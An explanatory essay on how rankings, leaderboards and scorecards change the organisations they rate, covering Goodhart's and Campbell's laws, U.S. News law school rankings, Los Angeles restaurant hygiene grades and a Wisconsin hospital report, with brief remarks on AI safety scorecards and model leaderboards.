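# How rankings, leaderboards and public AI safety scorecards change the organisations they rate

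## What public ratings are and why the rated react to them

A public rating is a published judgement of how good an organisation or a product is, usually given as a number, a grade or a place in a list. Magazines rate universities, governments rate hospitals, and nonprofit groups rate technology companies on how carefully they build artificial intelligence. The rated organisations also read these ratings and act on them. One American college offered its new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher in exchange for a $1 donation. College rankings at the time counted the share of alumni who gave anything, so a graduate who gave one dollar helped the college's ranking as much as one who gave a thousand. Espeland and Sauder (2009) describe this and several similar cases in *Rating the Rankings*.

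Sociologists call it reactivity when people or organisations change their behaviour because they are being measured, observed or evaluated. The change need not be silly or dishonest. A college that hires more teachers because a ranking takes class size into account is reacting just as much as the college with the vouchers. Reactivity is not limited to colleges. *Worlds of Rankings* (Ringel, Espeland, Sauder and colleagues, 2021) describes education ministries that wait anxiously for the international PISA tests of school pupils, companies that consult rankings before they buy software, and breeders of racing pigeons who use a ranking to sell their birds to wealthy buyers in Asia.

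### From questionnaires to institutions

The idea that measuring something can change it began as a worry about experiments, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell raised in 1957. People who fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes before an experiment may respond differently to the experiment simply because they filled it in. According to an article in The Psychologist, there is increasingly strong evidence that questionnaires sometimes change people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, especially when the questions concern an illness that matters to the person answering, although researchers usually assume that they don't.

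By the 1970s Campbell was applying the worry to whole social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (2011, a reprint of a 1974 paper) discusses a New Jersey experiment in which about 600 poor families received payments that raised their income to a guaranteed level, while another 600 received none. The guarantee did not make people work less. Critics replied that the families knew they were exceptional, since television crews had interviewed some of them and their equally poor neighbours were getting nothing, and that they might have worked hard because the public was watching. Campbell agreed that this was a problem, but said that any pilot programme would share it and only a permanent national policy could remove it.

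A family in an experiment reacts while researchers are still gathering data, but people can also react once the results are out. In *Reactivity in the human sciences*, Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) treat these as separate points of contact between science and the people it studies. People who learn of a category or prediction may act on it in ways that make it more or less accurate. For an organisation rated every year, the two stages overlap, because it produces next year's data while reacting to last year's result. Espeland and Sauder applied the concept of reactivity to such institutions in their study of how American law schools respond to rankings.

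Reactivity threatens the validity of an experiment because it leaves the experimenter unsure whether the data describe the people or their response to being studied. Raters, however, often want reactivity. Someone who publishes a hospital's infection rate, for example, usually hopes the hospital will act on it. U.S. News & World Report, the magazine whose rankings dominate American higher education, and its supporters argue that comparative figures help schools see their weaknesses and motivate schools to fix them.

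Definitions of reactivity divide in the same way. Marchionni and colleagues describe two standard definitions from work on data collection. The first covers any effect of people knowing they are being studied, while the second covers only the effects the researcher did not intend. A hospital that improves its hygiene after a poor score, as the rater hoped, is reacting in the first sense but not the second. The first sense suits public ratings better because it leaves open whether the reaction is good. The prevailing view among philosophers of science has similarly shifted, from holding that reactivity always spoils a study to holding that it sometimes does.

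Whether validity suffers depends on what has changed. If the hospital responds to the rating by cutting infections, its infection score improves and is still accurate. If it just stops recording some infections, the score improves just as much, but patients can learn less from it. The infection rate is an indicator, a single scored item within a rating. Safe care is the target quality, which the score is supposed to represent. Gaming means raising a score without improving the target quality, as the hospital does when it leaves infections unrecorded. Some American universities also game their rankings by encouraging or even requiring professors to take leave in spring, because the rankings calculate the ratio of students to faculty in the autumn.

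People also use "gaming" more loosely. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), an essay from the British higher education think tank HEPI, counts academics as gaming when they pick research topics to suit what they think journals want or bargain over the criteria for promotion. The essay concedes that some of them are just trying to survive in a demanding system. A topic chosen to please a journal may still produce good research, so under the narrower definition the choice is gaming only when the research is no better for it. Outsiders often find this hard to judge.

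### Rankings, leaderboards and scorecards

A ranking is a published order of organisations or products, in which one can rise only if another falls. A leaderboard is a continuously updated public ranking of AI models by their results on a test or by users' votes. A scorecard is a published set of grades or points for organisations' practices, policies or disclosures. These ratings differ in whether the score is relative or absolute, who supplies the evidence, and who acts on the result. Each difference affects how rated organisations respond.

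*Worlds of Rankings* opens with a university research manager telling a workshop that the university had won more outside funding than the year before, but that "we" had lost ground because several other universities had increased theirs by more. Every student in a class can get an A, every country can in principle hold a top credit rating, and everyone on a scorecard could pass, or everyone could fail. But one organisation can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Ringel and colleagues argue that this makes rankings much more likely than other ratings to produce competitive behaviour. Ranking also magnifies small differences, and a tenth of a point on one criterion can be enough to move an American school up or down the list. Leaderboards combine both kinds of rating. A model's score may be absolute, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly, but its position is relative,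 so a model that never changes will fall as newer ones arrive.

Rankings, leaderboards and scorecards rely on different kinds of evidence. When U.S. News first ranked colleges in 1983, it relied on reputation. From 1988 it added statistics, many of which the colleges submit themselves. For a leaderboard, the developer typically supplies a model and someone else runs the test or casts the votes, which makes it harder to misreport a figure but no harder to prepare for the test. Scorecard graders tend to rely on a company's published policies and reports, and sometimes its answers to a questionnaire. A company can therefore raise its grade by putting a commitment in writing, and graders may have no means of checking whether its staff keep it.

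The audience for university rankings includes applicants, alumni, employers, trustees and state legislators, and it tends to use them in ways the ranker never planned. Universities, for example, have used rankings to reward and fire administrators. Developers and researchers watch leaderboards, as do customers choosing a model. The audience for a safety scorecard is less obvious, because probably few people choose a chatbot by its maker's safety grade. A company therefore has little reason to care about its grade unless journalists, employees, investors or governments do.

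### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s come up in almost any discussion of measurement under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart coined one, now known as Goodhart's law, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His original wording was "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

The regularities in question were between measures of the money supply and national income. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and each tended to target the measure that had moved most steadily with income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He added that authorities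 that have set a target want to show they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it.

Goodhart's law concerns regularities that may have been real but depended on the institutions of their time. Steele (1999) makes clear in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law is not about spurious correlations.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, she wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it has become a target. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and much broader, since it drops the statistical relationship and applies to any measure. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, uses Strathern's wording and extends it to the metrics by which universities judge scientists. *Categorizing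 Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the name now covers several distinct failures. In each, someone uses a metric to improve a system and keeps optimising for it past the point where this helps.

Campbell's law comes from the 1974 paper, which Campbell presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, about a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Campbell described it as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the work behind it. The first is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

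Part of Campbell's evidence for the first law came from Chicago, where people trusted the census but suspected the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it.

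Police work illustrates both laws. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. One easy way was to delay recording a complaint until the case was closed, which made the rate a less reliable indicator. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found a worse problem in how burglary cases were cleared. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of earlier unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. This distorted sentencing as well as the clearance rate, because courts were giving lighter sentences to improve the rate.

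Campbell took these cases seriously but called the evidence predominantly anecdotal, and noted that some heavily used indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune. Both laws describe tendencies, and both are narrower than reactivity. Goodhart's law concerns a statistical relationship that stops holding when someone tries to exploit it, and Campbell's concerns damage that grows as more decisions depend on a number. Reactivity can also occur when no decision depends on the measurement, since a questionnaire can change people's feelings. Neither law was meant to describe beneficial reactivity, such as a hospital responding to a bad score by preventing infections.

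### Three views of what ratings do

People who agree that organisations react to being rated still disagree about the overall effect. On one view, ratings reshape the whole field to fit what they measure. Espeland and Sauder argue that rankings designed to reflect differences between schools end up creating and reinforcing them, as schools change their policies and spending to suit the criteria.

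Defenders of public ratings say that ratings improve the conduct of the organisations rated. Publishing ratings lets outsiders compare organisations they could not otherwise judge. It also shows organisations their own weaknesses, and the risk of embarrassment or losing customers gives them a reason to improve.

Others think that ratings change what organisations show more than what they do. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy or structure for outsiders to see but leaves its daily practice unchanged. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) makes the related point that audits of British universities seemed to test how well academics performed, but everyone involved knew they really tested how well academics could cope with an audit.

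### Who rates AI developers and models

AI companies now face all three forms of rating. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that orders models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI began publicly ranking models by how well their safeguards resist misuse (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The best-known scorecard of companies is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, as Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. In principle all nine could improve their grades at once. But AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called the index a "semiannual safety ranking" and reported that Anthropic had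 scored highest. A company that expects such coverage has reason to treat the index as a ranking too.

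## The view that rankings remake what they measure: the case of law schools

U.S. News first ranked American law schools in 1987 and has published the list every year since 1990. It ranked every accredited law school, whereas in most other graduate fields it ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools. In 2003, 178 of 186 law school deans signed a letter criticising the rankings, and the letter was sent to everyone who registered for the LSAT, the law school entrance test. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes the letter and the many ways in which schools adjusted to the ranking regardless.

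The first of the three views comes mostly from *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), which explains why a law school would reorganise itself around a measure that its own dean thinks is bad. The two sociologists drew on 136 interviews with deans, professors and administrators from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. At the time, U.S. News based 40% of a school's score on its reputation, measured by surveying academics, lawyers and judges. Selectivity counted for 25%, and half of that was the median LSAT score of new students. Graduates' success in finding work and passing the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law, counted for 20%. Faculty resources, mainly spending per student, counted for 15%.

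### How a ranking comes true

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. A ranking can work similarly. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but U.S. News puts one a few places lower because of a chance difference in its figures. If strong applicants then choose the higher-ranked one, the schools are no longer equal, and next year's ranking will correctly record a difference that this year's helped to create.

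Espeland and Sauder traced four ways this happens. The most direct is through outside audiences such as applicants and employers. U.S. News used to sort the schools below the top 50 into tiers. One administrator whose school had fallen from the second tier to the third called the result "a vicious cycle". Students asked why they should come to a third-tier school, employers asked why they should hire from one, and the school ended up with weaker students.

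A school's rank may also affect its next rank through the reputation surveys. Few professors or judges know much about 190 law schools, so a respondent with nothing else to go on may rely on where a school ranked last year. The evidence for this is mixed. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 2001 study by Richard Schmalbeck, who found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next survey. Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, used data bought from the magazine and found that ranks did influence the professors and lawyers who answered, particularly for lower-ranked schools. Respondents presumably know least about those schools.

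Rank also affects budgets. Espeland and Sauder write that the day rankings come out can bring champagne and bonuses or emergency meetings. One dean described trustees asking why they should give more to a school that was dropping, while alumni wondered whether to support a school "going in the wrong direction". A school that loses funding has less to spend on each student, which lowered its score again under the old formula.

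The last route is conformity, in which schools adopt the practices that the formula counts as signs of quality and over time come to look more like U.S. News's idea of a good school. This differs from the breakdown that Goodhart and Campbell described, because conformity makes the ranking more accurate by its own criteria, while faked figures make it less accurate. A close match between a rating and the field it covers is therefore weak evidence that the rating was right to begin with.

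The other mechanism in the 2007 study is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. To reduce a law school to a single number, U.S. News had to decide how much a bigger library should count relative to a better reputation. It gave the number of books 0.75% of the total score. Sauder and Lancaster point out that the rankers invented such weights, and that the order of schools depends on them. The law professor Jeffrey Stake built a website, the Ranking Game, where students could set their own weights, and even small changes substantially altered the order.

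Qualities that the ranking leaves out get less attention. The formula did not include teaching quality or racial diversity, both of which the deans' letter mentioned. It also ranked schools with different purposes on a single scale, so a school that had always trained lawyers for its own region now looked like a much weaker version of Yale.

The single scale also made schools look more different than they were. Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the underlying scores for 2000 to 2003 and got a bell curve, with most schools bunched in the middle, where U.S. News drew the lines between its tiers. Between 1994 and 2003, about 68% of the top 50 schools changed rank in a typical year, mostly because of tiny shifts in their own scores or those of schools ranked near them.

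### What changed inside the schools

Espeland and Sauder describe three kinds of change from their interviews: schools moved resources, redefined jobs and gamed the figures. Deans reported a dramatic rise in marketing spending, including on glossy brochures mailed to the people who fill in the reputation survey. Schools also shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores.

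Law schools had good reason to recruit students with high LSAT scores. The median score made up only 12.5% of the ranking formula, but a 1998 study by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, commissioned by the law schools' own association, found that it could account for 90% of the differences in rank, presumably because schools with high scorers also tend to have strong reputations and good job figures. The supply of high scorers is limited, though, so a school that pays one to enrol takes that student from another school. In *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, Henderson and Morriss (2006) called the competition a "positional arms race". They argued that schools outside the elite were spending heavily to improve their reputations, that elite schools were extending their lead anyway, and that students were paying for it in higher tuition.

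Jobs inside the schools changed as well. Careers staff had mostly advised students, but deans said that their main task was now to raise the employment figure as high as possible. In admissions, the LSAT came to outweigh the rest of the application. Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than 200 people for their 2016 book *Engines of Anxiety*. According to Higher Ed Dive, the book found that the preference for high scores had reduced Black and Latino enrolment and sent more aid to wealthier white and Asian applicants. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) quotes an official in the book who said that schools that let their scores fall for the sake of diversity expected to be "punished in the polls".

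The use of medians also changed which applicants helped a school's ranking. A median is the score of the middle student, so it doesn't matter how far below it the weaker half of the class scores. A school that has 201 places and wants a median of 168 needs 101 students with at least 168, and the other 100 can have any score. An applicant with 167 therefore helps the median no more than one with 150. The school may even prefer the applicant with 150 if that applicant has excellent college grades, because U.S. News also counts the median grade.

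Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues in *Which law schools are most aggressively pursuing admissions UGPA and LSAT medians?* (Excess of Democracy, 2023) that schools pass over good applicants for this reason. At the University of Georgia, the 75th-percentile LSAT score was 169 and the median was 168, but the 25th percentile was 156. A school looking for the best possible class would be very unlikely to end up with that distribution by chance.

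Other tactics were gaming in the narrow sense. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several. Schools encouraged unqualified people to apply so they could reject more applicants and look more selective. They kept the first-year class small, then took top students from other schools. They also gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

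U.S. News sometimes closed these loopholes. After the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, began requiring more detailed jobs data, the magazine gave more weight to permanent, full-time jobs for which a law degree is needed or useful. ABA Journal's *US News rankings change with better jobs data* reports that the University of San Francisco fell 38 places in the next ranking and the University of Mississippi rose 33.

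A few schools reported false figures. In 2011 Villanova disclosed that staff had knowingly reported inflated LSAT scores and grades to the ABA, which publicly censured the school. A year later the ABA censured the University of Illinois and fined it $250,000 for false admissions data covering six entering classes. These cases can't be explained as a difference of opinion about what makes a good school. But few such cases have come to light, and they are poor evidence of what the typical school does.

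### How much applicants respond

The interviews show that deans feared a fall in the rankings. Whether that fear was justified depends on how applicants respond, which Sauder and Lancaster tried to measure. They followed applications and enrolment at 174 schools from 1996 to 2003 and compared each school with itself in other years, so lasting advantages such as a good location or a famous tax programme could not explain the results.

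A school in the top 50 that rose one place got about 19 more applications. The share of admitted students who enrolled rose by 0.18 percentage points, and the share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more rose by 0.13 percentage points. Being in the top tier rather than the bottom tier brought a school about 177 more applications.

The numbers for a single place are small, and Sauder and Lancaster concede that the effects are not immense. A big fall can have a larger effect. The University of Wisconsin dropped from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 rankings, and the following year its applications fell by nearly 20%, compared with an average fall of 9% for the top tier. It had 170 fewer applicants with high LSAT scores. Wisconsin is an extreme case, however, since few schools fall 20 places in a year.

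They also tested whether a change in rank leads to further changes. When the share of high-scoring applicants rose by one percentage point, a school's next rank improved by about half a place. This confirms a feedback loop, but multiplying the two estimates shows that it is weak. A school that fell ten places would lose about 1.3 percentage points from its share of high scorers, which would lower its rank by only a little over half a place more. If falls in rank do lead to long downward spirals, most of the effect must come through budgets or reputation, which the study did not cover.

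More recent data cast doubt even on the first step. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, ordered law schools by the LSAT scores and college grades of the students who enrolled, using data from 2014 to 2023. They then checked whether schools that rose in the U.S. News ranking also rose in this order a year later. If applicants were following the ranking, the two should have moved together. For changes in rank between 2014–15 and 2020–21, the correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.12 to 0.09. Frye and Ryan conclude that law schools can safely ignore U.S. News.

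The data don't fully support that advice. If a school that falls in the rankings uses scholarships to recruit more high scorers, its new class may be as strong as before or stronger. The correlation would then be close to zero because the school had reacted strongly. Frye and Ryan acknowledge that deans may reshape a class after a drop. Applicants may also ignore a move from 31st to 35th but still care whether a school is 30th or 130th.

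Researchers disagree about where rank influences applicants most. Stake and Alexeev found that it did so mainly at lower-ranked schools. *Law School Rankings* (2022), on Credit Slips, describes a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017 that found nearly the opposite: students cared about rank among Harvard, Stanford and Yale, and much less below that. Employers may not react to rank changes at all. Stake and Alexeev found no evidence that a change in rank affected graduates' salaries or their chances of a job, which considerably weakens the case that rankings change schools through outside audiences.

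Deans' belief that small differences matter may be enough, though, to change how schools behave. A dean who expects applicants to avoid a school that falls in the rankings will spend money to prevent the fall, so the ranking affects spending even if the dean's fear is exaggerated.

### The boycott and the new formula

In a 2009 paper, Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools could not simply ignore the rankings. Yale, then ranked first, tried to do so on 16 November 2022, when its dean, Heather Gerken, called the criteria "profoundly flawed" and announced that the school would no longer take part. Harvard also pulled out (Fortune, *Yale, Harvard Law Schools Dump U.S. News School Rankings*, 2022).

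Their complaints were close to what deans had been telling sociologists for two decades. Yale objected that median test scores and grades made up 20% of the ranking, which pushed schools to spend their aid on high scorers. According to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*, Yale also complained that U.S. News counted student debt against a school but ignored programmes that forgive the loans of graduates in public-interest work. BestColleges reported that Harvard's dean, John Manning, made much the same point about aid. Yale and Harvard were the only two law schools that gave aid entirely by need. They had evidently resisted the pressure they described, probably because applicants would want to go there whatever their rank.

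By February 2023, 42 schools had joined the boycott, according to a list on TaxProf Blog. Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Law School Ranking* noted that they included 12 of the "T14", the 14 schools that had traditionally led the ranking. Others stayed in because they feared what would replace the old formula. Russell Korobkin had defended the rankings in a 1998 article and by 2022 was dean at UCLA, then in 15th place. TaxProf Blog (2022) reported that he worried U.S. News would give even more weight to college grades, which are hard to compare between colleges.

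The boycotters had less power than they seemed to. On 2 January 2023 U.S. News wrote to the schools that it would rank all of them from public data, whether or not they cooperated. In the same letter, reproduced in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023), it promised to give less weight to reputation and more to graduates' employment and bar exam results. U.S. News also dropped spending per student, which the ABA did not publish, from the formula.

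| Part of the formula | 2003 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar passage | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

Most of this shift came in a single year. Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings* lists the weight on employment after graduation as rising from 14% to 33% of the total and the weight on first-time bar passage from 3% to 18%, while the weight on the median LSAT fell from 11.25% to 5%. The new weights could move a school a long way even if nothing about it had changed. Models by the admissions consultant Mike Spivey projected that the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota would climb from 127th to 94th (TaxProf Blog, *The Law Schools Most Impacted By The Methodology Changes*, 2023).

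The boycott changed the ranking a good deal, but it did not stop U.S. News from ranking the schools. Yale came first again, tied with Stanford. For the 2024 list, 144 schools answered the magazine's survey, according to ABA Journal's *Shake-up in US News' 2024 law school rankings*. Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip On Legal Academia's Soul* (2026) reports that most schools still take part.

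The new formula offers a test of Espeland and Sauder's argument, because schools that respond to what U.S. News counts should now put more effort into helping students find jobs and pass the bar exam. Muller thought they ought to, and in TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Don't Double The Size Of Their Career Development Departments* (2024), he called it "academic malpractice" not to double the careers staff. It is harder to find out how many schools took this advice.

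The best evidence so far comes from Muller's analysis of how schools handled a surge in applicants, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Impact of the Law School Applicant Surge on Discount Rates, Class Sizes* (2026). Schools could use the surge to cut scholarships, take more students, raise their medians or improve the lower half of their classes. Total enrolment grew by about 7.5%, and scholarships roughly kept pace with inflation. Median LSAT scores rose only slightly at most schools. The 25th-percentile scores and grades rose faster, although U.S. News does not count them.

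Muller interprets this as a sign that schools are thinking about jobs and bar passage, since students near the bottom of the class are the most likely to fail the exam or struggle to find work. If so, the schools are still reacting to the ranking, but to a better indicator than before. However, a large increase in good applicants could strengthen the bottom of a class under any ranking formula, and Muller had no comparison group to distinguish the two explanations. Muller also found no common strategy among the top 100 schools, which is some evidence against the idea that one ranking pushes them all in the same direction.

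Schools ranked on outcomes are still tempted to select students who will improve their results. A school can raise its bar passage rate by teaching better, but also by admitting only people who were likely to pass anyway, much as surgeons with public report cards can lower their death rates by refusing the sickest patients.

The new list is also less stable. In TaxProf Blog's *Could Yale Really Drop to #5* (2026), Muller explains that schools' scores are now so close that a small change in employment figures, or even in rounding, can reorder them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, treats the rankings before and after 2023 as separate regimes and says the T14 no longer exists as a group. Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News wanted more movement, because a dean has little reason to worry about a rank that never changes.

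### Whether the ranking was the cause

The 2007 study relies heavily on what people in law schools said about their own decisions. Interviews can show how deans explain a change, but not how much of it would have happened anyway. A dean who cuts need-based aid may find it convenient to blame U.S. News. Law schools also had other reasons to spend more on marketing or to care about graduates' jobs, since tuition was rising and students expected more in return. And because the magazine ranks every accredited school, researchers have no unranked schools to use as a comparison.

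Some of the evidence, however, is hard to explain without the ranking. Law schools have little reason to send glossy brochures to the people who fill in the U.S. News survey except to influence their answers. Schools might provide temporary jobs out of kindness to graduates, but pursuing a median to the disadvantage of everyone just below it makes sense only if somebody is counting medians. The case for the ranking as a cause is therefore strongest for responses that fit a detail of the formula, and weaker for broad trends such as higher spending.

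During the boycott, several deans told reporters that the prestige of the T14 rested on long-standing public perception and that U.S. News had hardly created it, according to TaxProf Blog (2022). Their argument is reasonable for the top of the list, since Yale was first for 34 years in a row and people would have known it was a famous law school without the ranking. The argument is much weaker for the middle of the list, where scores were almost the same and the public could not have distinguished the 48th school from the 53rd.

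What happened after 2023 may support these deans less than it first seems to. Above the Law (2025) complained that the ranking had once been a crude but useful guide to prestige, which implies that lawyers know which schools are prestigious without looking at the current list. But the order they have in mind may be partly a product of the ranking, which had listed much the same top 14 for three decades. Settling the question would require good measures of reputation from before 1987, or waiting to see whether opinion slowly shifts to match the new list.

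Law may also be a special case because it has one dominant ranker. Business schools have faced rankings from U.S. News, Business Week, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, which use different criteria. Sauder and Espeland argued in a 2005 conference paper that several rankings are better than one. A school that does badly on one list can point to another, and no single formula becomes everyone's definition of quality. AI developers are closer to business schools in this respect, since FAR.AI, Chatbot Arena and the Future of Life Institute rate them or their models on different things.

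Business schools still react to rankings. In a 1996 study that Sauder and Lancaster cite, Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer found that even small changes in the Business Week rankings set off identity crises inside the schools. The most serious known case of ranking fraud in American higher education happened at Temple University's business school. Its online MBA held first place in the U.S. News list for several years with the help of false data, and in 2022 a federal judge sentenced the school's former dean, Moshe Porat, to 14 months in prison.

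## The view that public scores improve conduct

Published scores are easier to defend for restaurant hygiene than for law schools, because nearly everyone agrees on what a dirty kitchen is, while people disagree about what a good legal education is. Hygiene scores also give diners information they would otherwise lack, since few of them ever see the kitchen.

The argument for publishing scores has four steps. Outsiders can't judge quality for themselves, so a restaurant that spends money on hygiene attracts no more customers than one that doesn't. A published score shows them the difference. They act on it, for example by avoiding restaurants with low scores. Those restaurants then improve, because cleaning the kitchen costs less than losing customers. The first step follows the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 that sellers may be unable to profit from good quality if buyers can't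 recognise it. The later steps are less secure, because the score may be wrong, people may ignore it, or the restaurant may find a cheaper way to raise it than cleaning.

Organisations also have reasons other than losing customers to respond to a bad score. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, distinguish three ways a published score can lead to better care. Patients may choose a different hospital. Managers may want to protect the hospital's reputation, even if no patients leave. Or managers may learn where the hospital is weak and feel a professional duty to fix it. A confidential report would give managers the same information, so anyone arguing for public scores has to show that publicity adds something.

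### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

For years the best-known evidence came from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 received a card showing the number instead of a letter.

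Inspectors had been scoring the restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspections from 1996 to 1998 with the sales tax records of about 13,500 restaurants. They estimated that compulsory grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

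However, the scores could have risen without kitchens getting cleaner if inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could cost an owner money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors did not control. They found that admissions fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

This figure was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. While planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle to build on the result, the three researchers found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuated so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They then re-examined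 the Los Angeles case to see why the effect had been so clear there, extending the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009.

The longer series showed that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before the original study began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and cases were still falling when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards.

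Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as the rate in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran the original model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and got the same apparent benefit. The model also wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend over time, when one was falling and the other rising. When the researchers corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

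In a reply published alongside the reanalysis, Jin and Leslie (2019) wrote that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. If the effect had spread from Los Angeles, it should also have appeared there first, since inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants. But the decline was equally large and quick across the region, and it had begun four years before the cards. The outbreak explains the decline much better than the cards do.

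Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures, so the evidence that diners respond to grades still stands. But the hospital data were the main reason to believe that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without them, lenient inspectors could explain part of the rise in scores. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

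A later project in San Francisco gives more direct evidence that public scores work by influencing customers. When the review site Yelp began posting the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

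### A hospital report in Wisconsin

A study of Wisconsin hospitals comes closer to testing whether publicity adds anything to private feedback. In 2001 an employers' cooperative near Madison published a report that rated deaths and complications at 24 local hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. The report listed the best hospitals at the top, with a band of colour, and the cooperative distributed it in the local newspaper and through employers. Researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report.

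Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, surveyed the hospitals about nine months later. They asked about seven ways of improving obstetric care, an area in which eight of the 24 hospitals had scored badly. Hospitals in the public report were pursuing an average of 3.4 of them, compared with 2.5 at hospitals with a private report and 2.0 at hospitals with none. The gap was much wider among low-scoring hospitals, many of which blamed their scores on haemorrhage after birth. Of the low scorers in the public report, 88% were working to reduce it, compared with 27% of those with a private report, who knew just as much about their own results, and 9% of those with no report.

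Of the eight hospitals whose poor obstetric scores were published, only one still had a poor score two years later. About two-thirds of the poor scorers that received a private report still scored poorly, as did a slightly smaller share of those that received no report. This comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after study because hospitals with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway, and the low scorers in the other two groups had the same chance to do so.

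The evidence that publicity caused the difference is fairly thin. Eight hospitals is a small number, and the researchers did not choose the public group at random. The cooperative may already have been pressing those hospitals to improve. In a second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, the public and private groups improved by almost the same amount, and both did better than hospitals with no report. That result supports the learning route. The advantage of publicity reappeared only when Hibbard and colleagues left out one large hospital in the public group whose obstetric results had worsened.

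Meanwhile, the researchers checked 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones. Only 4% of the people who had come across the report initially used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too.

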